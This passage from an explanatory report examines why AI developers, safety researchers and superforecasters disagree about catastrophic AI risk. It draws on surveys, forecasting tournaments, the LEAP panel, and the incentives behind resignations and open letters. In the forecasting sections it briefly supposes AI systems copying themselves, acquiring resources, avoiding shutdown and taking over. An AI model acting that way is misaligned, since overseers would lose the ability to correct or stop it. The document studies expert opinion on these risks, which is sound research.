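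Many of these researchers expected ordinary engineering to make AI safe, as LeCun did a year later, before the Munk debate. Seventeen considered misuse a bigger problem. Eleven thought AGI less dangerous than other threats to humanity, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, which began during the interviews, may have influenced some of them.

Many researchers had no settled opinion. Of the 95 who responded to the first argument, 55 accepted it at some point in the conversation and 58 rejected it at some point, so at least 18 did both. On the second argument, at least 15 of 91 did both. The labels are rough, because one person assigned most of them and nobody checked them all systematically. Still, only 41% of interviewees had heard of AI alignment, so many were probably giving a first reaction.

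Of the 82 people who answered Gates's follow-up email, 42 said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. This gives some support to the idea that researchers were unfamiliar with the arguments, but a lasting effect does not mean that Gates had persuaded them. People who had accepted the first argument were less likely to report a lasting effect than those who had not. None of the 13 people who had shown some interest in working on alignment reported any new action.

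Academics in 2022 were slightly more likely than people in industry to accept both arguments, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This result does not contradict the split that Field found, because the 2022 analysis grouped all companies together, whereas Field compared universities with the few companies that build the most capable models.

### The culture of the AI safety community

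Outside theorists and safety researchers also have colleagues, funders and shared assumptions. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) examines how people who worry about AI's gravest risks form a community and produce knowledge. The researchers studied online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. They argue that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. They also argue that the community has brought together followers of effective altruism and longtermism (the view that protecting the long-term future should be a priority).

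To show how this can shape a career, they describe a hypothetical computer science student who joins a discussion group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and decides to work on AI risk. The student then takes a job building language models at a technology company and keeps reading safety papers on the community's forums. If the student later told Field about fears of automated AI research, we might attribute those fears to working in a laboratory, even though the student had them before taking the job. Selection and social influence would then explain part of what looks like an effect of working close to the technology.

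Money also helped the community grow. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to its causes through the FTX Future Fund, which closed after his company went bankrupt. In an interview with Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said that some computer science professors had used grants from the fund to take a semester off teaching, without looking into the ideas behind the money. Ahmed had also met people who did not share all the community's ideas but liked its company. Both groups could make the community's beliefs look more uniform than they are.

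The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* about ideology and power in AI. Jenna Burrell, one of its editors, told Hendrix that she had asked around for papers that had not been published elsewhere, and that the contributors reviewed one another's work. Critics of the safety community can therefore also form a like-minded group.

Members of a community can share forums and funders and still reach different conclusions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) describes interviews with 17 AI safety experts, who were asked to give their own views and not defer to other people's. They disagreed with one another more than the interviewer had expected. This counts against the idea that members simply adopt the community's beliefs, although the experts could have taken the same basic worry from the community and differed over the details.

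Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that people worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but may have lost some of academia's strengths. The critical culture the professor described to Field may be one of them. It can make academics slow to accept that AI has changed, but it also gives them a reason to look for mistakes in arguments their colleagues already believe.

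## Forecasting tournaments and structured arguments between opponents

If two groups disagree because each knows something the other does not, their estimates should move closer together once they share what they know. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice. It recruited people with very different estimates of AI risk, paid them to argue with one another for weeks or months, and compared their forecasts over time.

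### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general. The Forecasting Research Institute and Rose Hadshar describe a four-stage process in which participants wrote their own forecasts and revised them in teams. Each team also summarised its members' main arguments.

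Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 until then, so the institute used a substitute called "reciprocal scoring" for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and those whose predictions came closest scored best. The institute also offered prizes for good written arguments, which gave people a financial reason to try to persuade the other side. These were the median forecasts for AI:

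| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 humans remain | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

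The experts' median probability that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 was nearly six times the superforecasters', and their median for human extinction from AI by then was eight times as high. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*.

The two groups' disagreement was not mainly about when AGI would arrive. After the tournament, the institute asked some participants to assume AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median for human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' figure. When the institute extended the deadline for extinction to 2200, the medians were 3% and 7%. Extending the deadline reduced the ratio between the two medians more than assuming AGI did.

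The superforecasters gave low estimates but did not dismiss the risk from AI. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among risks to humanity, both groups gave AI the largest share.

Participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts, a skill measured by reciprocal scoring, gave lower estimates of the risk. In the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among 16 superforecasters and 0.24% among five AI experts. The institute suggests giving these people's forecasts more weight if reciprocal scores correlate with accuracy over long periods, which nobody yet knows. But the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters. Superforecasters are a small community and have discussed forecasts with one another for years, so they may know their colleagues' opinions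 better without knowing more about AI.

### Why so few people changed their minds

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result could soon prove them wrong. They note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. But the difference between near and distant forecasts could also arise without bias, because someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only once it is far more capable should give ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for 2100.

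Participants who gave higher estimates of AI risk also tended to give higher estimates of biological and nuclear risk. Knowing about machine learning is unlikely to make someone more afraid of a pandemic, so part of the disagreement probably comes from differences in general outlook. Recruitment may have contributed to these differences, since 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the announcement cited dropout rates of 51% among experts and 19% among superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas.

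Some participants blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details of the question in the meantime. Another doubted that slow comment threads could change anyone's mind on such a complex subject. The blogger Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had hardly come across the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside a dozen other questions was too short to absorb them.

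### The adversarial collaboration of 2023

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an adversarial collaboration with 22 people, giving them more time and a single main question. In this format, opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds, often with a neutral moderator. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results, and the journal *Risk Analysis* later published a version as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

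The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. In the tournament they had all put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%, and their reasoning had impressed the organisers or other participants. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew AI well, and the institute expected them to put it above 10%. The institute started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk and also paid for the study.

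The institute asked whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse in which either the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year or the population stayed below a million, for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left billions of people alive in a large economy would not count.

Over eight weeks, participants debated on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The institute gave the sceptics extra reading on AI risk and held question-and-answer sessions with specialists from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency.

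| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start and end | 0.54%, 0.46% | 28.4%, 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank by about five percentage points, almost entirely because concerned participants became less worried. Six of them lowered their estimates and none raised them. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and three of the six said they lowered their estimates because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously than they had expected. That reason had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates and four lowered them. Their median rose slightly, but their mean fell.

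Unfamiliarity with the other side's case cannot explain much of this gap. When participants listed the best arguments for each side at the end, they generally described their opponents' case much as the opponents did. The concerned group knew that the sceptics distrusted theories without real-life examples and found it hard to see how an AI could kill every last person. The sceptics knew that their opponents thought alignment was technically hard and expected competition to make developers careless. A few participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and summarising an argument is easier than seeing why someone finds it convincing.

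Both groups also knew the sceptics' point that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. A concerned participant answered that many things would have to go right for it to survive. These two framings can lead to very different estimates. If extinction requires five independent failures, each with a 30% chance, the risk is 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%. If survival requires five independent successes, each with a 90% chance, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. A commenter on the institute's summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the point about survival when they described the concerned case.

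The study's design limits what we can infer from the lack of convergence. The institute chose people because they disagreed, so the size of the gap doesn't measure how far apart any two professions are. The sceptics had also given low estimates after months of argument in the tournament, so they were unlikely to include people whom those arguments easily persuade.

### What a crux is worth

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all about whether an event would happen by 2030. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and studied four in more depth. To compare the cruxes, Rosenberg and colleagues measured how much each participant should expect to learn from the answer to each one, which they call the crux's value of information.

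In one of their examples, a concerned person starts with a 25% estimate of catastrophe and thinks a certain event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. If it happens, the person's estimate will fall to 6.2%. If it does not, the estimate will rise to 29.7%. Weighted by their chances, the two possible estimates have to average out to the one the person holds now:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%.

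If they averaged 30%, the person would already have reason to raise the estimate to 30%.

One way to score this crux is to ask how much of the person's uncertainty it would remove. In information theory, the uncertainty about a yes-or-no question with probability *p* is its entropy,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0 when the answer is certain. At 25% the entropy is 0.811. It would fall to 0.335 if the event happened and rise to 0.878 if it didn't, for an average of 0.769. The person can therefore expect the crux to remove about 0.042, or 5% of the original uncertainty. An oracle who revealed whether AI would cause a catastrophe would remove all of it. At least half of the participants in each group had a crux that was worth at least 5–10% as much to them as the oracle's answer.

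A crux can be informative to both sides without bringing them together. Rosenberg and colleagues also describe a sceptic who starts at 1%, gives a crux a 20% chance, and would move to 3.37% if the event happened and to 0.41% if it did not. Suppose the two examples concern the same event. The gap between the sceptic and the concerned person would shrink from 24 percentage points to about 2.8 if the event happened and grow to 29.3 if it didn't. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the average gap would still be 24 points.

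If two people agree on how likely an event is, they can't expect learning whether it happens to narrow the gap between their estimates of catastrophe, unless one outcome would reverse whose estimate is higher. A crux that should bring them closer therefore usually has to be something whose likelihood they also dispute. For example, suppose a worried person thinks testers have a 50% chance of finding a dangerous ability in AI by 2030, and would put the chance of catastrophe at 32% if they found it and 18% if they didn't. A sceptic thinks the testers have a 10% chance of finding it, and would put catastrophe at 5.5% if they did and 0.5% if they didn't. Their current estimates of catastrophe are 25% and 1%. The worried person expects the evidence to raise the sceptic's estimate to 3% on average, while the sceptic expects it to lower the worried person's to 19.4%, so each expects the other to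 move closer.

The study's best crux of this kind had much the same form. It was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer should narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%. Sceptics wanted real demonstrations to back up the theory, while concerned participants would be reassured if years of progress passed without any.

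The 5% figure applies to one question at a time. Rosenberg and colleagues did not ask how people would change their estimates if several surprising things happened together, so all the events of the 2020s combined could close more of the gap. The sceptics' low estimates also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of rising to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

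The two groups also needed different evidence to change their minds. The concerned participants' strongest cruxes were mostly about progress in alignment, and the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that seek power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many measures of AI's abilities mattered little to either group. One of the most informative questions was whether a participant's own peers would change their minds. People may simply defer to their peers, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that they would take a change of mind among people they trust as a sign that something important had happened.

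### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' forecasts were much closer when the institute asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm. The median sceptic put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the human population or make people very unhappy with their lives within the next 1,000 years at 30%, and the median concerned participant put it at 40%. The concerned participants placed most of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread it more evenly over the millennium.

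Both groups expected AI to become very capable. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, compared with 88% for the median concerned participant. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. Some sceptics thought that a powerful AI would also need strong physical abilities, and that people would still have to do a long list of awkward tasks.

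This gives some support to the rival explanation that the two sides are answering different questions. A sceptic who expects trouble in 2300 and a worried researcher who expects it in 2040 may agree that AI is dangerous. Similar totals could also hide different fears, since one person might expect extinction and another mass unhappiness. The definition of catastrophe mattered less than the deadline. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity before 2100, which would leave many survivors, the medians were still 1% and 32%.

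### Missing information or different starting points

The collaboration suggests that missing information is not the main cause of the disagreement, at least among people who already think carefully about AI. The two groups seem to have started from different assumptions about what usually happens. Sceptics began with the observation that the world tends to change slowly, while concerned participants began with the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Each group had chosen its own reference class, and the arrival of a more intelligent species does not belong in the sceptics' class.

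People with different starting points can treat new evidence in the same way and still disagree widely. Suppose both sides see evidence that is three times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by three. The sceptics' 0.12% becomes about 0.36%, and the concerned group's 20% becomes about 43%, so the gap in percentage points more than doubles. To move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not.

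One concerned participant lowered an estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out since humans appeared. The reference-class explanation predicts this kind of change, but this was one person, and Rosenberg and colleagues did not assign comparisons at random.

The groups also disagreed about how far to trust theory. Concerned participants gave more weight to arguments with several logical steps, while sceptics doubted that such arguments help to predict the future. One reader who replied to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary thought this difference came from the positions people had to defend, because a sceptic can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, while someone who predicts an unprecedented event needs a theory of why it will happen. Another reader accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong,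 whoever has to make them, and that a good one should have persuaded more of the superforecasters. This reader also suspected that safety researchers were biased because they would be some of the most important people in history if they were right.

The study is only indirect evidence about the disagreement between people who build AI and people who reason about it from outside. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group consisted largely of safety researchers and other researchers, so neither group included a typical machine-learning engineer. If anything, the sceptics were further from the technology, and several admitted that they lacked the expertise to answer technical questions such as the future price of computing power. Engineers who doubt the risk might give different reasons and respond to different evidence.

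### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025, the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
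|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters had expected an AI to win Olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030. Both groups underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology, specifically in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate when the experts answered within their own fields. As individuals, neither superforecasters nor experts were more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change or a continuation of existing trends.

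That the experts were less wrong about AI is a weak reason to trust them more about catastrophe. People who had forecast the short-range questions well gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk than those who had forecast them badly, and the correlations were all close to zero. Thirty-eight questions, only some of them about AI, are also a small basis for judging anyone's view of 2100.

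Predicting test scores may require different skills from predicting a catastrophe. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that the people with the best records on AI built them mostly by extending technical trends, and have done worse at predicting politics and culture. The chance of a catastrophe depends on how governments and companies respond as well as on what AI can do. The collaboration also suggests that capability alone doesn't settle the risk, because its sceptics expected very capable AI this century and still gave catastrophe a low probability.

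The errors do weaken one argument for the superforecasters' calm. Some had reasoned that advanced AI might require new breakthroughs, but progress since 2022 gives them less reason to expect a long wait. The institute will learn more in 2030, when it can score the next set of questions. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

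### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute also runs the three-year panel mentioned earlier, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). About once a month it surveys superforecasters, members of the public and four kinds of expert: computer scientists, economists, people from industry and policy researchers. The panellists do not have to argue with one another, so the panel measures how opinions change in response to events rather than debate.

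In the first three waves, in 2025, experts tended to expect more AI progress than superforecasters where the two groups disagreed. By the eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in June 2026, superforecasters had come to expect a prominent software milestone sooner than experts did. The milestone was an AI that succeeds 80% of the time at programming tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median superforecaster expected this in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

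Even these forecasts may have been too cautious. In the same wave, experts and superforecasters expected AI to manage tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026. METR reported just over three hours for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The same people had also moved closer to agreement on how much AI will change society by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute measured this on a ten-point scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap roughly halved. Nine months of AI progress apparently did more to bring these groups together than months of discussion had in 2022, although the questions were different and a technology's importance is easier to agree on than its chance of causing human extinction.

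In the ninth wave, superforecasters thought a smaller disaster was more likely than experts did. They gave a 70% chance, and experts 62%, that an event driven by AI would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. For catastrophes that kill more than 10% of humanity, the Forecasting Research Institute's published summary gives medians only for experts. The experts' median chance that AI would cause one by 2100 was 2% if progress until 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Rapid progress means that AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Part of the disagreement about risk could therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress. The collaboration found little sign of this, but its participants mostly considered narrower measures of AI's abilities.

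The latest wave with published results, the tenth, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026 and covered the benefits of AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected American life expectancy to reach 95 years by 2100 if AI progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. Like many AI Impacts respondents, the panel's experts think the same advances could bring large benefits and also carry a serious chance of disaster.

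One question asked the panel what share of its members would later judge AI progress to have been slow, moderate or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as probabilities, so someone who was certain that 30% of the panel would choose "rapid" would have appeared to give rapid progress a 30% chance. The institute corrected its description after readers pointed out the error.

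In the panel's first three waves, the Forecasting Research Institute found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry experts and policy experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to disagreement between individuals and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. If building AI strongly affected how people see its future, computer scientists' forecasts should have differed from economists'. However, none of the four categories isolates frontier-laboratory researchers, and the comparison predates the catastrophe forecasts of 2026.

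## What resignations, open letters and changes of mind show about incentives

The members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gain little by giving a high or low estimate of AI risk, but many people who build AI have a fortune at stake. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, reports that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic will soon be billionaires or worth at least $10 million. Surveys seldom ask respondents what they own, so better evidence about incentives comes from people whose job or stake changed, and from people who spoke out despite what they could lose.

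### What each version predicts

The most familiar version of the incentive explanation is that salaries and shares make AI developers play down the risk. If so, those with the most money at stake should be the calmest, and they should become more worried, or readier to admit it, once they leave or sell their shares.

A second version predicts the opposite. A warning that a product could end the world also advertises how powerful the product is. It may attract investors and persuade governments to adopt safety rules that large companies can afford but start-ups cannot. If this version is right, warnings should come mainly from people who still own shares, should make the company look good, and should fade once the speaker no longer has a financial stake.

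Outside theorists and safety researchers have incentives too, because raising the alarm may win them grants, invitations and standing. If these incentives shape their views, their worry should decline when a funder disappears. The closure of the FTX Future Fund in 2022 could have tested this, but nobody appears to have recorded its grantees' risk estimates before and after. Guggenheim reports that OpenAI and Anthropic staff are looking for philanthropic causes. If some of them fund AI safety, some researchers' grants will depend on the value of the companies they criticise.

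In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio describes a non-financial incentive. He says that most people want to see themselves as good, so AI researchers find it painful to think that their life's work may have contributed to something terrible. He expects people to brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. This motive could affect a professor as much as an engineer who owns company shares.

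A resignation is a weaker test of whether incentives shape views on AI risk than it seems, because worry is often what causes it. Someone who becomes alarmed, resigns and then speaks out changed their mind while the company was still paying them. A better test would be whether people's views change after their finances or position change for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as lay-offs or a fall in the share price.

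### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in spring 2023. According to MIT Sloan, he had long thought that computer models were less powerful than the human brain, but Fortune (2023) quotes him as saying he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether machines would become more intelligent than people. The Christian Science Monitor's *Heed the warning signs Godfather of AI cautions misuse of AI* reports that he wanted to talk about safety without considering Google's business, and felt he couldn't while Google paid him. In DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he denies that he left to criticise Google and says that it "has acted very responsibly".

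By Hinton's own account, his job limited what he said in public but did not stop him from becoming worried. That supports the idea that company staff keep quiet about their fears, but counts against the stronger idea that a salary prevents them from having any. Hinton was retiring after a long and celebrated career, so a younger engineer with the same fears would have had more to lose by leaving.

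Bengio changed his mind about AI risk while keeping the same job. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's 2019 book about the danger of losing control of AI and understood the argument, but he thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and still felt good about his research. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he first looked for its failures. Within a month or two its command of language had impressed him, and GPT-4 then showed progress in reasoning, although he suspected that its developers had mostly just used more computing power and data. He became 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. He then read more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

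The timing of Bengio's change of mind fits a response to new systems much better than a response to money, since a university was paying him throughout. His self-image gave him a reason to stay calm, and in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* he says he would really like to be convinced there is no need to worry. He has gained attention as a campaigner, but only after changing his mind. Knowing the arguments may also not be enough to change someone's mind. Bengio remained optimistic overall after reading Russell's book, until he revised his forecast of when the danger would arrive.

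Yann LeCun was still not worried about AI risk in 2026, after he had left Meta. In 2023 the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI, and The Decoder pointed out that LeCun and Meta were missing from the list. At the time, a critic could have attributed his lack of concern to Meta's money. He now has a new stake, because he left to found a start-up that is developing an alternative to large language models and will benefit if investors decide that language models are a dead end. But he already held that view before the Munk debate, years before he founded the company.

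In these three cases, no change of opinion followed a change of financial interest. But all three men were famous and financially secure, so incentives might affect less established people more.

### Exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement forbidding them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Piper wrote that anyone who refused to sign or broke the terms could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned (quoted in Willison 2024). For many people that equity was probably worth millions of dollars.

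Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes the reply from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have existed, and that he had not known about it. According to Gizmodo, leaked documents then showed that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing such terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company apologised and released most former staff from the ban on criticism, except where it applied to both sides.

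Such an agreement makes silence hard to interpret. Before May 2024, a former OpenAI employee who said nothing about AI risk might have been unworried or protecting a large sum of money. Even if OpenAI never enforced the terms, people who feared enforcement had the same reason to keep quiet.

The release was also close to the test described above, since the company changed the consequences of speaking for many people at once, whatever they believed. Twelve days later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They named human extinction among the possible results of losing control of AI, and argued that the companies had strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board,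 regulators and an independent organisation, and to support open criticism. They also asked the companies not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The release may have encouraged some people to sign, but the scandal that caused it had also drawn attention to the subject. Before the release, at least one signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI without accepting new confidentiality obligations, even though refusing could have cost him his shares.

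The signatures show more clearly how employment affects speech. Six of the eight former employees gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four all worked at OpenAI. Thirteen people are too few for precise comparisons, but we would expect this pattern if people with a job to lose were more afraid to speak.

### What 1,171 employees asked for

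Two years later, far more staff signed a public statement. One version of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July, lists 1,171 signatories from frontier AI companies, some of them anonymous. The count had risen to 1,324 by early August (Willison, 2026).

The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. It says leading companies believe they could be close to automating that research, and that there is "a real risk" of progress outrunning people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It also says competition makes it hard for any company or country to slow down alone.

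The letter gives no probabilities, does not mention extinction, and does not ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said they did not want a pause but were concerned about how the technology was advancing (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% could sign it as easily as someone who puts it at 50%, because both might want society to have a way to slow AI development before it needs one. Journalists who cite the signatures as evidence that lab staff expect disaster are attributing to the signatories an estimate they never gave.

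Signing was also fairly safe. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so staff at those companies who signed were agreeing with their bosses. When a GitHub user saved a copy of the list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*), it had 1,134 signatures, of which 267 (24%) were anonymous. Four of the five current employees who signed the 2024 letter withheld their names. Employees may have become less afraid since then, but the later text was also much milder towards employers.

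Critics who see such statements as self-serving can point out that an industry-wide slowdown would hurt the leading companies less than stopping alone would, and might preserve their lead. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind, is worried about AI but shares some of this suspicion. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, he says that the companies exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that anyone doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". In September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down and Altman agreed. Both their companies still launched new models that month, though OpenAI said it had held back a more powerful one.

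### Whether the warnings are marketing

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 set off a series of warnings from staff at AI laboratories. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was "not a marketing stunt". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces his posts and the replies from colleagues and others in the industry.

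Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied with the estimate of more than 10% within a decade mentioned earlier. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI said he did not know how likely literal extinction was, but that humanity would need luck to avoid all the ways AI could go badly. Later that month Neel Nanda, speaking for himself in a video that the non-profit Palisade Research collected, put the chance that AI could lead to human extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high".

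These people's denials that they are marketing prove little, because a marketer would say the same. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote that he would burn his equity "to the ground" for a 1% higher chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do so once Anthropic's planned stock-market flotation had raised billions. The offer can't be tested, because nobody can raise the chance of survival by destroying shares.

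Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he gave up his Anthropic equity by leaving after four months, two months before any of it would have vested. He said he therefore no longer gained anything by inflating Anthropic's value. That is true of Anthropic, but he still held shares in OpenAI, so general excitement about AI could have made him richer. However, he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which would have been a strange way to promote them.

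One resignation that costs the speaker a lot of money can be better evidence of honesty than dozens of posts. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 200 are really worried. If warnings cost nothing, perhaps 20% of the worried staff will issue one, along with 5% of the others, who do it only for publicity. That makes 40 sincere warnings and 40 insincere ones. If a warning costs most people a large sum, perhaps 5% of the worried staff and only one of the other 800 will still speak, so ten of the 11 warnings will be sincere. These numbers are invented, and a sincere warning can still be wrong.

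The staff's statements are also hard to explain as advertising. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did not have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one, though he also said the company was trying its best. Coxon claimed that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. If he is right, they have an incentive to play down the danger in public. His claim is second-hand, but Field's interviewees, who spoke anonymously and so had no publicity to gain, also rated automated AI research among the worst risks.

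The marketing objection is stronger when the warning comes from a company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism to pause AI development, while disclosing that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code. Investors could take that figure as a boast even if Anthropic meant it as a warning. Reuters also reported that Anthropic planned to caution investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list dangers in investor disclosures partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the caution is weak evidence of what executives believe. It is also consistent with Michael I. Jordan's suspicion that talk of doom is a way to prepare excuses for future shareholders.

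Money does not predict the tone of executives' statements very well either. Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both benefit when demand for AI grows. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) contrasts the recent warnings with Huang's enthusiasm for a new OpenAI model, about which he said "AGI has arrived". If the same interest can lead to either warnings or celebration, it cannot explain why the two men responded differently.

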